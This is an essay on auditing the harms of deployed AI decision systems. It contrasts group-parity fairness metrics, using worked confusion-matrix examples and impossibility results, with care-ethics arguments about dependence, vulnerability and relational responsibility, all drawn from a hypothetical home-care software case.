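# Care ethics and group-parity metrics in auditing the harms of deployed AI systems

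## What a fairness audit measures and what care ethics asks

A fairness audit checks whether an AI system already in use treats groups of people evenly. Auditors usually compare rates, such as how often the system wrongly flags women and how often it wrongly flags men. Care ethics, a family of moral theories that start from relationships in which people need and give care, raises different questions about the same system, such as who depends on it, how badly an error hurts them, and who must answer to them for it.

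A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. A state agency pays aides to help disabled people at home, and it uses software to flag clients who get more hours than they need. The software wrongly flags Ruth and Daniel, who need all their hours, and each loses four hours of help a day. Ruth's daughter lives nearby and can cover most of the lost hours. Daniel lives alone and cannot get out of bed without a paid aide.

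If Ruth and Daniel belong to the same demographic group, each error adds one to the same count. If the software had flagged a second person in Ruth's position instead of Daniel, no rate in the audit would have changed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists this among the known limits of group fairness criteria, most of which compare decisions or errors and "remain agnostic to downstream consequences".

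### Who audits, and what they can see

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. Auditors can count as independent even if they work for the company that built the system, as long as they are separate enough from the team that engineered it.

It matters who commissions an audit. Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation under audit, which usually also picks and pays them. External auditors, such as journalists, academics and advocacy groups, have no contract and choose their own targets. They often struggle to get the information they need, and companies may retaliate when the results come out. Public bodies also conduct audits. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from a forum of four British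 regulators, notes that many regulators already have the power to inspect algorithms in an investigation. It also reports that there are few agreed standards outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, and that an audit without such standards can offer advice but no assurance. Sometimes little happens after an audit, particularly because the people affected have no means of redress.

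Access depends on the auditor's position. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes a company's own teams, who can examine the model and its training data, from outside researchers and users, who typically see only inputs and outputs. This may be less of a handicap for parity audits than it sounds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained other networks to estimate the gap between two groups in each classifier's average predictions. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's internals did. These were toy models with five inputs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a state's software, but the direction makes sense because a parity gap measures a difference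 in outputs.

To compare errors, an auditor needs to know each person's group, what the system decided, and whether the decision was right. Correctness is often the hardest to establish because somebody has to reassess the case. Even a cooperative agency may share only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an audit by journalists in which the city ran the tests itself and returned counts for each group, because European data protection law barred it from sharing individual records. Such counts don't show individual circumstances, such as who lives alone.

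### Four rates from one table

A confusion matrix is the standard summary of a system's correct and incorrect decisions. It sorts people by what the system decided and what was true of them. Suppose the agency has 1,000 clients in each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Has surplus hours, flagged (true positive) | 400 | 160 |
| Has surplus hours, not flagged (false negative) | 100 | 40 |
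| Needs every hour, flagged (false positive) | 100 | 160 |
| Needs every hour, not flagged (true negative) | 400 | 640 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the system predicts, here surplus hours. It is 50% in A and 20% in B. Ruth and Daniel are counted in the third row. The same counts give four rates.

| Rate | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
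| Selection rate | Flagged people among everyone in the group | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 320 / 1,000 = 32% |
| False positive rate | Flagged people among those who need every hour | 100 / 500 = 20% | 160 / 800 = 20% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people among everyone in the group | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 160 / 1,000 = 16% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people among all flagged people | 100 / 500 = 20% | 160 / 320 = 50% |

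Under a group-parity metric, a system is fair when a chosen rate is equal across groups. This software is exactly fair by the false positive rate but badly unfair to B by the false discovery rate, since half of all flags in B are mistakes. It is also unfair to B by the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, but unfair to A by the selection rate.

Which rate matters most depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A cut to someone's care looks more like detention, at least for a person in Daniel's position.

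The best-known dispute over such figures concerned COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and she proved that this difference made some such conflict unavoidable.

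### Why the four rates cannot all match

Part of the conflict arises because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. In A that is 20% × 50% = 10%, and in B it is 20% × 80% = 16%. If base rates differ, the two groups can match on both measures only when both are zero, so the four rates cannot all be equal once the software wrongly flags even one person.

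Chouldechova's identity ties in the false discovery rate. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of people with surplus hours whom the software misses. Then, for any yes-or-no classifier that flags some people correctly:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. Suppose the agency wants flags in B to be as reliable as those in A, with a false discovery rate of 20%, while still catching 160 of the 200 people with surplus hours. The formula then gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, so the software can wrongly flag only 40 people in B. Clients in A who need every hour are then four times as likely to lose some as clients in B who need every hour.

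In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a companion result for systems that output a probability. They set three conditions. In each group, a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of having the predicted property. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the property, and also among people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to caseworkers' estimates as well as to software.

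Some combinations are still possible. If the software flags 200 people in each group and half of those flags are wrong, then the selection rate (20%), the false positive share (10%) and the false discovery rate (50%) all match. Only the false positive rate differs, at 20% in A and 12.5% in B. This is consistent with *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), which shows that equal selection rates and equally meaningful scores cannot coexist when base rates differ. Its condition on scores also covers the people the system doesn't flag, and there the groups do differ, since half of A's unflagged clients have surplus hours, against one in eight of B's. The paper also warns auditors that as long as the two groups' data differ, no finite list of parity checks can certify a system as fair, because some further check will fail.

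These theorems rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but they do not imply that narrowing one gap always widens another. They therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' statement that, when base rates differ, reducing bias on the false positive rate will "invariably" increase it on another measure. A bad system can often improve on every measure before it faces a trade-off. Suppose, changing one figure in the table, that an earlier version of the software wrongly flagged 480 people in B, and the agency cut that to 320 with everything else unchanged. B's false positive rate falls from 60% to 40%, its false positive share from 48% to 32%, its false discovery rate from 75% to 67% and its selection rate from 64% to 48%. All four move closer to A's figures.

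How much room remains to satisfy these metrics together depends on how exact the equality has to be. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps between groups of up to five percentage points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of flags, and found many combinations that satisfy all three limits when base rates differ by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it is most restrictive when the permitted gaps are close to zero.

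The tests by Bell and colleagues on real data had more mixed results. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where rural and urban base rates were 12 points apart, a suitable selection of people existed for almost any list length. None existed for the German exam, where the gap was 18 points, or for boys and girls on the Ukrainian-language exam, where the gap was only 6 points but the outcome was rare. Bell and colleagues also used the true outcomes to search for these selections, so the successful tests show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a developer could train a model to find it.

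### Care, dependence and vulnerability

Settling all of these disputes would still leave no way to tell Ruth's error from Daniel's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes care ethics as the view that relationships and dependencies have moral significance in themselves. Carol Gilligan, Joan Tronto and Eva Feder Kittay developed it in different directions, and Robert Goodin reached a related position from the idea of protecting the vulnerable. The part useful for an audit may be called relational responsibility, which one party owes to another because it is in a position to help or harm them. The agency controls whether Daniel gets out of bed, so on this view it owes him an answer even if its average across 2,000 clients is acceptable.

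Dependence means needing a particular person, institution or system to meet an important need, with few or no alternatives. It need not be a defect. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) argues that everyone passes through periods of dependency, that people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled", and that assistance is better understood as a resource than as a limitation. Ruth and Daniel both need care, but only Daniel depends on the agency for nearly all of it. Ruth could become just as dependent within a week if her daughter moved away, so an auditor cannot infer dependence from a diagnosis.

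Vulnerability is susceptibility to a given harm, and it varies with the person, the situation and the power others hold. In *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) complained that bioethicists relied on the idea without an adequate theory of it. In the interview *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (University of Edinburgh, 2021), Rogers separates the inherent vulnerability that all human beings share, such as the need for food and shelter, from situational vulnerability, which comes from a person's context. Influenza, for example, is more dangerous to someone already in poor health than to a healthy person. Two people can be equally vulnerable but not equally dependent. A rich man with Daniel's paralysis is just as susceptible to pressure sores, but he can hire another aide by the evening. Severity, which differs from both vulnerability and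 dependence, is how bad an outcome is for the person who suffers it, given that person's circumstances. All three vary within demographic groups, and comparing group A with group B cannot detect that variation.

### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

The mildest proposal for making audits take vulnerability seriously is to add it to a parity audit. The auditor still compares A with B, but also publishes separate error rates for clients with and without other help at home. This is stratified reporting, which gives results for each level of vulnerability or dependence without combining them into a single score. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much worse Daniel's loss is than Ruth's, but someone does have to record which clients have other help.

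Another proposal is to give each wrongful cut a vulnerability weight, a number that makes harm to a more vulnerable or dependent person count for more in the audit's total. If Daniel's cut counts as five and Ruth's as one, software that makes fewer mistakes like Daniel's and more like Ruth's can score better without making fewer mistakes overall. The auditor can still compare groups, using weighted totals, but someone has to justify counting Daniel's cut five times as much as Ruth's.

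The most radical proposal is to replace parity altogether. The audit might instead use a harm floor, an outcome considered unacceptable for anyone regardless of the averages, such as a whole day in bed without help. Or it might examine how the agency responds to each dependent client who complains. But an agency could keep every client above the floor and still wrongly cut hours far more often in one ethnic group than in another, and no figure in the audit would show the disparity.

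Objections to one proposal often don't apply to the others. The loss of evidence about discrimination is a strong objection to replacing parity metrics but no objection to supplementing them. Similarly, the difficulty of choosing a weight is no objection to a harm floor, which an auditor can also use alongside parity metrics.

Choosing among the proposals takes several kinds of evidence. Moral argument can establish whether dependence gives a reason for extra concern, but it is unlikely to yield a specific weight such as five. Arithmetic can show when a weight would change an audit's verdict, but not whether the weight is right. Records of real systems, such as welfare screening in Amsterdam or care formulas in Arkansas and Australia, document what went wrong and whether a parity audit would have caught it, but a handful of cases cannot show how common such failures are. Experiments with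 chatbots can isolate the effect of a user's circumstances, though under artificial conditions. Studies of the scoring tools are needed to test whether anyone can measure vulnerability consistently enough to use it in an audit. The texts of laws and standards establish only what auditors are already required to check.

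## The moral argument from dependence and vulnerability

An auditor who gives Daniel's lost hours more weight than Ruth's owes Ruth an explanation. Care ethicists would base it on the relationship between people who need care and people who provide it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, who is not a care ethicist, would base it on the power that some people have over other people's interests. Both arguments give good reason to think that the two errors differ morally, but neither establishes by how much.

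### Rights, responsibility and who is hurt more

Care ethics grew out of a dispute over a psychological scale. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from obeying to avoid punishment up to applying universal principles of justice. He derived the stages from interviews with boys and men, and women who took his tests tended to score at stage three, where goodness means pleasing and helping others. Gilligan (1985), in *In a Different Voice*, suggested that the scale might be at fault. She interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to continue a pregnancy. They often described the moral problem as one of exercising care and avoiding hurt, and Kohlberg's scoring ranked this reasoning as immature.

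Gilligan called Kohlberg's conception a morality of rights and the women's conception a morality of responsibility. A morality of rights mainly requires people not to interfere with one another, while a morality of responsibility requires them to notice trouble and relieve it. In one of Kohlberg's test questions, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Someone who scores high on Kohlberg's scale argues that the right to life outranks the right to property. One of Gilligan's interviewees asked instead who would be hurt more, the druggist by losing money or the wife by losing her life. Both arguments favour the wife, but the interviewee's depends on what would happen to these people.

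Ruth and Daniel have the same right to the hours they need, and the agency has violated it in the same way. A false positive rate counts both violations, but Gilligan's interviewee would also want to know what happened in each home the next morning.

A sample of twenty-nine women, all referred by counselling services, cannot show how women in general reason. EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan* (2024) also notes that later studies found less difference between the sexes than Gilligan first claimed. This weakens her psychology more than her ethics, because the severity of an outcome matters morally whoever tends to notice it. Gilligan thought that moral maturity combined responsibility with rights, and that the women she studied reached it by recognising "the equal right of all persons to care".

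### What caring involves

In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings describes a carer as becoming absorbed in the situation of another person, the "cared-for", and for a time working towards that person's goals instead of the carer's own. The caring is complete only when the cared-for receives it and responds, if only with visible relief, so a sincere and hard-working carer can still fail.

Noddings had parents and teachers in mind. Joan Tronto made the idea easier to apply to institutions by dividing care into four phases, each with its own virtue. Someone has to notice a need (attentiveness), take it on (responsibility), do the work well (competence) and find out how the recipient is doing (responsiveness). The state agency could fail Daniel at any of these. It might never learn that he lives alone, or it might know but think someone else is responsible for helping him in the mornings. It might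 assign him an aide who cannot operate his hoist. Or it might do all this properly but give him no way to report that the aide has stopped coming. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which citizens share the work of care on the basis of trust and solidarity.

Responsiveness gives the person in need a voice, and *Caring for Structural Vulnerabilities* (Payson, 2019) explains why care ethicists consider this so important. Beyond bare survival, needs vary with people's plans and circumstances, so an outsider who doesn't ask will often get them wrong. Asking also respects someone as a particular person. Payson doesn't think a carer must accept every answer, since people can misjudge their own needs, but the carer should help them clarify their view rather than substitute her own.

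Eva Feder Kittay drew attention to the people who provide care. Her main target was John Rawls, whose theory of justice describes fair terms of cooperation among citizens who can all contribute over a complete life. Kittay objected that this leaves out people who cannot contribute and those who look after them. A daughter who gives up a job to care for her mother cannot compete for income on equal terms, and if she falls ill she will need support herself. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) describe Kittay's alternative, which she called *doulia*, in the essay collection *Vulnerability*. The carer supports the dependent person and the wider society supports the carer, whether or not the dependent person can ever repay anyone.

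### Goodin's argument, premise by premise

Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, a book of 1985, began with duties that almost everyone accepts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have special duties to their children, friends and clients, and to anyone to whom they have made a promise.
2. The usual explanation is that people take these duties on voluntarily. But many of them, especially within families, fall on people who never agreed to them.
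3. In all these relationships, one person's interests are particularly open to harm from another's actions and choices.
4. This vulnerability explains the duties better than consent does.
5. The same vulnerability also exists between people with no family tie, contract or promise between them.
6. So people have special duties to anyone whose interests are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices.

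Promises are the hardest test for the fourth premise, because a promise looks like a pure act of will. Goodin answers, in a passage quoted in the online commentary *Promises and Contracts*, that promises matter because the expectations they create become "crucial components in the plans of others". If a neighbour promises to drive Daniel to hospital, Daniel won't book a taxi, and he will be stranded if the neighbour backs out. This explains most promises well, but it has trouble with a promise that the other person never believed, which still seems to bind a little although nobody has relied on it. Such cases count against Goodin's view that vulnerability is the main source of special duties, but the argument for weighting only requires vulnerability to be one source among several.

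Mackenzie and colleagues classify Goodin as a welfare consequentialist. He holds that people ought to promote one another's interests, and that a relationship matters because it puts one person in a good position to help or harm another. Noddings holds that the relationship has moral importance of its own. An auditor can find Goodin's version easier to use because the duty to protect someone comes in degrees. It falls on anyone able to help, but most heavily on those to whom that person is most vulnerable. This places the agency near the top of those who might help Daniel. The same reasoning can rank the agency's clients, since its decision about four hours affects Daniel's interests far more than Ruth's. Of all the arguments in this literature, this one supports unequal weights most directly.

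Goodin also argued that a stronger party can easily exploit a weaker one when it controls something the weaker party needs, has discretion over whether to provide it, and is the only available source. Daniel's situation meets all three conditions. The last one does not apply to Ruth, at least for now, because she has a daughter nearby.

Margaret Urban Walker objected to Goodin's step from familiar relationships to strangers. In a chapter of *Vulnerability*, Dodds sets out Walker's distinction between dependency-in-fact and vulnerability-in-principle. A small child depends in fact on her own parents. A sick stranger overseas is vulnerable in principle to millions of people, any of whom could pay for treatment, and Goodin's principle does not identify who should. Walker argued that his examples persuade because law and custom have already made someone responsible. She added that assigning responsibility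 creates new vulnerability. Children are vulnerable to their own parents' moods partly because society puts those parents in charge and tells everyone else not to interfere.

Walker's objection limits the scope of Goodin's argument, but it does not remove the agency's duty to Daniel, because the state has already given the agency the job. Her point about new vulnerability even strengthens that duty, since the way the state organised Daniel's care made him rely on the agency's timetable.

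Kittay gave a harder case, in which a slaveholder comes to depend on a slave for food and nursing. Goodin's principle seems to give the slave a special duty to protect the slaveholder, but Kittay held that the injustice of the relationship can cancel that duty. If she is right, working out who owes what requires knowing not only who depends on whom, but also how the dependence arose and whether anyone was entitled to impose it.

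### A condition everyone shares, and conditions that vary

The legal theorist Martha Fineman would reject a vulnerability weight. In *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*, Fineman (2021) defines vulnerability as the susceptibility to change that comes with having a body. On her account, everyone is always vulnerable, and to the same degree. She objects to the phrase "vulnerable populations" because it separates some people from the rest and encourages the rest to think themselves safe. During the coronavirus pandemic, for example, she says people outside the groups that officials named as vulnerable could feel free to ignore advice on masks and distancing.

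Vulnerability that everyone shares equally cannot justify giving some people's harms more weight than others'. If the auditor multiplies every wrongful cut by the same number, no comparison changes. In Fineman's theory, however, dependence on particular institutions changes over a lifetime, and resilience, her word for the ability to cope with change, comes from resources that families, schools, employers and governments provide unevenly. An auditor could base weights on these differences without contradicting her, though she would probably think it a distraction. *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017) argues for asking first whether institutions are well designed, and it leaves open what form the state's response should take.

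Mackenzie and colleagues keep the idea that everyone is vulnerable but classify vulnerability by its source. They start from Rogers's distinction between inherent and situational vulnerability, and note that even the inherent kind varies with age, health and disability. They single out pathogenic vulnerability, a situational kind that arises from abuse, injustice or a policy that backfires. They also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is only potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which already calls for action to limit harm.

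Catriona Mackenzie uses the case of an asylum seeker in a detention centre to show what Fineman's emphasis on the body misses. The man may well become mentally ill, but the main causes would be persecution at home and the policy of the country detaining him. Susan Dodds describes a policy that was meant to help. In the 1980s Australia moved people with mental illness out of institutions without providing enough care in the community. Some came to rely on their children, who were under eighteen and so too young to qualify for a carer's payment.

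Daniel is vulnerable in all three ways. His paralysis is an inherent source of vulnerability, and living alone is a situational one. If the agency discouraged him from making other arrangements and then cut his hours because of a faulty flag, it added a pathogenic one. Identifying these causes helps in deciding what to fix and who should fix it, but the categories don't rank severity, since inherent and situational vulnerabilities can each be trivial or fatal. The distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability comes closer to a ranking, because the agency can use it to decide whom to help first. However, it ranks only urgency and doesn't measure how much worse one person's loss is than another's.

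An auditor who gives extra weight to vulnerability may also count the same harm twice. Goodin treats vulnerability as a source of obligation in its own right. Mackenzie and colleagues think it more plausible that vulnerability is a sign of other moral claims, such as need or likely harm, though they do not argue the point. If they are right, and the auditor has already scored Daniel's cut as severe because he spent the day in bed, the score includes most of what his vulnerability was a sign of, and a further weight would add it again. A vulnerability weight makes better sense when the auditor cannot observe what happened to each client and uses living alone as a stand-in. It may also make sense if depending on the agency makes the error more wrong as well as more harmful, just as a guardian who steals from a ward does something worse than a stranger who steals the same amount.

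### When many people share the work

Relational responsibility is fairly easy to assign when one person looks after another. It is harder in the home-care case, where legislators set the budget, a company writes the software, officials choose the threshold for a flag, and a caseworker signs the letter. Each can point to a choice that somebody else made. Political theorists call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

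In *Moral Understandings* (1998), Walker treated responsibility as something people negotiate in practice, through customs about who must do what and who may demand an account from whom. On this view, when people offer the excuse that nobody was responsible, the work has often been divided in a way that suited somebody. The useful questions are how it came to be divided that way and whether Daniel can call anyone to account.

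In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young contrasted a liability model of responsibility, under which people look for the agent whose wrongful act caused the harm, with a social connection model. Young thought the liability model missed injustices that arise from ordinary, lawful behaviour. Her example is a mother who faces homelessness although no landlord or employer has broken a rule. Under the social connection model, everyone who helps to sustain an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can discharge only by acting together. Those who have more power over the structure, or benefit more from it, should do more. Young held that the people who suffer the injustice also share this responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in ending it.

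Young's theory that everyone is responsible would not usually excuse an agency for a wrongful cut, though the agency might welcome it. She kept the liability model for cases with an identifiable wrongdoer, and a wrongful cut usually has one, since some public body decided to act on the flag. Her own model fits background conditions better, such as a budget that leaves the agency looking for hours to cut. Under it, legislators and voters would be responsible for changing that budget, while the agency remained answerable for Daniel's letter.

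In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), Goodin argued that special responsibilities are a way of carrying out general duties. Everyone has some duty to protect people, and people are better protected when particular agents look after particular people. When this arrangement fails, as it does for refugees, the general duty remains and others must step in. By the same reasoning, a state that hands Daniel's care to an agency, which relies on a software company, still has a duty to him if they let him down.

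### Paternalism, favouritism and unpaid carers

An agency that has classed Daniel as highly vulnerable may begin to make his decisions for him. Governments have used the language of vulnerability in this way. Mackenzie cites a 2007 Australian law that invoked the vulnerability of children in remote Indigenous communities to justify coercive intervention there. Mackenzie and colleagues think Goodin's theory is open to such uses because it concentrates on protection and too little on people's ability to run their own lives. They would make autonomy the aim of protection wherever possible. They understand autonomy as relational, an ability that people develop and keep with other people's support. Daniel's aide supports his autonomy by getting him out of bed so that he can decide what to do with the day.

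Giving extra weight to wrongful cuts also restricts the agency and leaves Daniel's choices alone, so it is less paternalistic than most protective measures. The remaining difficulty is that someone has to know who visits Daniel and what they do there to give him that weight, and a client who prefers to keep this private may lose the protection.

Favouritism is a more serious problem for Noddings than for Goodin. She wrote in *Caring* that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people to whom she was already obliged. Many readers took this as proof that care ethics needs impartial principles. A caseworker who followed the same reasoning might find extra hours for the clients she knew best. Goodin, by contrast, starts from what people owe their families and uses it to show that they owe something similar to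 strangers whose interests depend on them.

A vulnerability weight is also impartial if it applies to everyone in the same circumstances. Daniel's cut counts for more because he has no other help, and any other client without help gets the same weight, whether or not a caseworker likes them. But Noddings would point out that such a rule is based on a category of clients, and someone still has to ask Daniel himself whether the hours are at the right time of day.

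The case of Ruth's daughter is the most awkward objection to weighting by dependence. Ruth's cut counts for less because her daughter can cover the hours. But four hours a day is 28 hours a week of unpaid work, and the audit records it as a mild outcome. Software that learned to make its mistakes on clients with devoted relatives would score well, and those relatives, who are often women, would have to do the extra work.

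Care ethicists saw this danger early. In Gilligan's account of moral development, women passed through a stage at which they equated goodness with self-sacrifice, and left it when they began to include themselves among the people they must not hurt. Fineman calls the carer's position derivative dependency, because someone who looks after a dependent person then needs money, time and support from elsewhere. She reports critics' reply that caring for a child is a personal choice, like buying a Porsche, and that society has no reason to subsidise either. She answered that employers and the state benefit from the workers and citizens whom carers raise. That answer gives little support to Ruth's daughter, whose work produces no future employees. Kittay's argument supports her better, because everyone has needed such care and may need it again. The best repair is to treat carers as people whom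 the error affects and to count the daughter's hours alongside Ruth's. Daniel's cut may still be judged worse, but by a smaller margin.

### Whether care presupposes justice

Several of these objections rest on the idea that care depends on justice. We can't say that the agency ought to meet Daniel's needs until we know what he and other clients are entitled to and who should pay. Kittay's example of the slave supports the same point from the carer's side, because people can give attentive care within an arrangement that nobody should have to endure.

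Virginia Held gave the best-known reply. She accepted that justice has its own sphere, including courts and basic rights, but held that care is the more fundamental value. She argued that families have often kept children alive with very little justice, whereas without care nobody would survive to have rights. Payson quotes her as calling care the "wider and deeper context" in which people should pursue justice. Held is surely right that people need care before they can claim rights, but care should not always take priority when it conflicts with justice. If the agency has 40 spare hours and 20 clients who each need four more, everyone involved still needs a fair way to divide the hours, however much they care.

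Care can also hide an injustice by drawing attention to its effects. The philosopher Alison Jaggar compared social structure in care thinking to a picture frame, which the viewer is aware of but hardly looks at. Payson develops the point with G. A. Cohen's objection to an argument about taxing the rich. According to that argument, the top rate should stay at 40% if raising it to 60% would lead talented people to work less and leave the poor worse off. Cohen replied that this treats the choices of the rich as if they were outside anyone's control, when someone could ask them to justify working less. Similarly, a caring official may move hours from Ruth to Daniel within a fixed budget and never ask who set the budget or why.

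These arguments favour using care and justice together, as Gilligan proposed. A public agency must answer to clients whose care it wrongly cuts and must also treat groups of clients fairly, and doing one well does not excuse failing at the other. Even Fineman, who has criticised equality as a standard for decades, accepts it for voting and equal pay, and wants the law to keep treating discrimination as a wrong. She objects to applying it to relationships that are unequal by nature, such as that between parent and child, where comparing like with like gives little guidance. A home-care agency has this kind of relationship with a man who cannot get out of bed without its help.

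### The size of a weight

If the argument so far is sound, a wrongful cut to Daniel's hours matters more than an identical cut to Ruth's, so an auditor should give his more weight. Suppose the agency could change its software to prevent one wrongful cut like Daniel's, but the change would cause three more like Ruth's. An auditor who gives Daniel a weight of two and Ruth a weight of one would reject the change, and an auditor who gives Daniel five would approve it. Both could cite Gilligan and Goodin equally well. Goodin's duty grows with the power to affect someone's interests, but his premises don't determine how steeply.

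More careful definitions don't solve the problem. Rogers and colleagues observe that vulnerability is usually defined as a raised risk of harm, a reduced capacity to protect oneself, or both. These two criteria can rank clients in opposite orders. One client may get dangerous infections whenever her care lapses but have a lawyer sister who will appeal within a day. Another may be in better health but unable to read the letter announcing the cut. Giving each client a single weight requires deciding how much one criterion counts relative to the other, and no argument in this literature establishes that.

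Some care ethicists would refuse to look for the right weight. A weight of five implies that five wrongful cuts to people like Ruth are as bad as one to someone like Daniel, and that enough small losses can outweigh any large one. A consequentialist such as Goodin can accept adding up harms this way. When asked for the principle behind her decisions, one of Gilligan's interviewees named responsibility and caring, but added that putting it into practice "is still going to leave you with conflict". Someone who shares her view may prefer a harm floor, which rules out leaving a person in bed all day no matter how many minor errors doing so would prevent.

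If an agency wants a number, it will have to choose and defend one. Payson's case for hearing from people in need suggests asking the clients. Clients in Ruth's position, and the relatives who help them, would need a say as much as those in Daniel's, because giving more weight to Daniel makes the agency more willing to accept mistakes that take hours from them.

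## What parity metrics leave out and what they protect

Gilligan and Goodin wrote about human decision-makers, not software. The scholars who have since applied relational ethics to AI seldom propose a numerical weight. Most of them argue that an inquiry into harm should not start with comparing rates between groups, or at least should not end there.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews covered group fairness, the family of measures to which parity metrics belong. Of the 25 other studies, 23 treated fairness as something that history and power shape, and seven held that certain systems, such as surveillance tools, cannot be made fair and should not be built. The researchers had planned to record which metrics both literatures used, but dropped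 the question for the humanities because it did not apply. Some of this contrast comes from the selection, since one ground for including a humanities study was that it criticised engineers' approaches. The lack of an answer about metrics is still a problem for auditors, because they have to measure something.

### Beginning with the people hit hardest

An auditor who followed Birhane and Cummins's *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019) would start with the people a system harms most and look for remedies that work for them, even if the majority gains nothing. Birhane and Cummins also want developers to understand a pattern before using it to make predictions. In the home-care case, the agency would have to find out why some clients seem to have surplus hours before training software to find more such clients. A client may have used fewer hours last year because her aide repeatedly failed to arrive.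 Birhane and Cummins accept that technical fixes are necessary, but warn that a fix can hide a bias without removing it.

Their approach relies on comparing groups more than it first appears to. They want to centre people who are "disproportionally impacted", and identifying those people requires a comparison. Complaints are another way to find them, but a client who cannot read the agency's letter is unlikely to complain.

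Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, offer an explanation of why an organisation might overlook such a client. Moral distance is the tendency to behave worse towards people one does not see. They divide it into proximity distance, caused by separation in space, time or culture, and bureaucratic distance, caused by hierarchy, the division of a task among many people and blind attachment to rules. They argue that automated decisions increase both. Their main example is Amazon, which used software to rate its delivery drivers and dismissed some of them by automatic email. Amazon fired one driver after its app had rated her "great". A manager who had driven the same route might have known the reasons for her figures, and would at least have had to speak to her.

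Villegas-Galaviz and Martin want developers to pay attention to people's relationships, circumstances, vulnerability and voice. They add that these ideas would not work as a checklist of principles, which is a problem for auditors because much of an audit consists of working through a checklist. They offer care ethics as a supplement to existing approaches, and they concede that distance limits favouritism and makes common standards easier to apply.

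Their case is mostly conceptual. They draw on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and on writing about drone pilots, neither of which shows that caseworkers with software treat clients worse than caseworkers with paper files did. Even before software, an agency could cut Daniel's hours by form letter. But the idea of moral distance fits a parity audit rather well. The confusion matrix includes Daniel only as one of the wrongly flagged people in his group, which is a very distant view of him. That same distance allows an outsider to do the audit without reading anyone's care file.

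Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, acknowledge that writers on relational ethics have rarely turned it into principles that developers or regulators could act on. Their own attempt draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They ask developers to work with communities over the long term and to record whom they consulted and how they used the answers. An auditor could check for this record, but it would not prove that the developers had listened.

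### Wrongs that are not differences

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that parity metrics miss a whole class of injustice. They rely on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative injustice, where what a person is due depends on what other people get, and non-comparative injustice, where a person has a claim to certain treatment regardless of what happens to anyone else. Their example is a judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case. No group does better than any other, but the judge still wrongs each prisoner who qualifies for parole.

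The home-care agency could do the same by cutting the hours of all 2,000 clients. Half the clients in group A need every hour, as do 80% of those in group B. The selection rate and the false positive rate would both be 100% in each group, so the agency would achieve parity on both measures. The false discovery rate would differ, at 50% in A and 80% in B, so Fazelpour and Lipton slightly overstate the point when they say that fairness metrics cannot detect such cases at all. But the false discovery rates differ only because the base rates do. If half of each group needed every hour, the rates would be equal, and 1,000 people would still lose hours they need.

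A parity audit already contains most of the information needed to notice when a system harms every group equally. The auditor has to calculate each group's false positive rate before comparing them, and a rate of 100% is alarming whatever the other group's rate is. An audit that reports only the gap between the rates can hide this harm. Publishing the rates as well would expose an agency that cut everyone's hours, but not wrongs the audit doesn't measure, such as cutting someone's hours without explaining why or giving them a chance to object.

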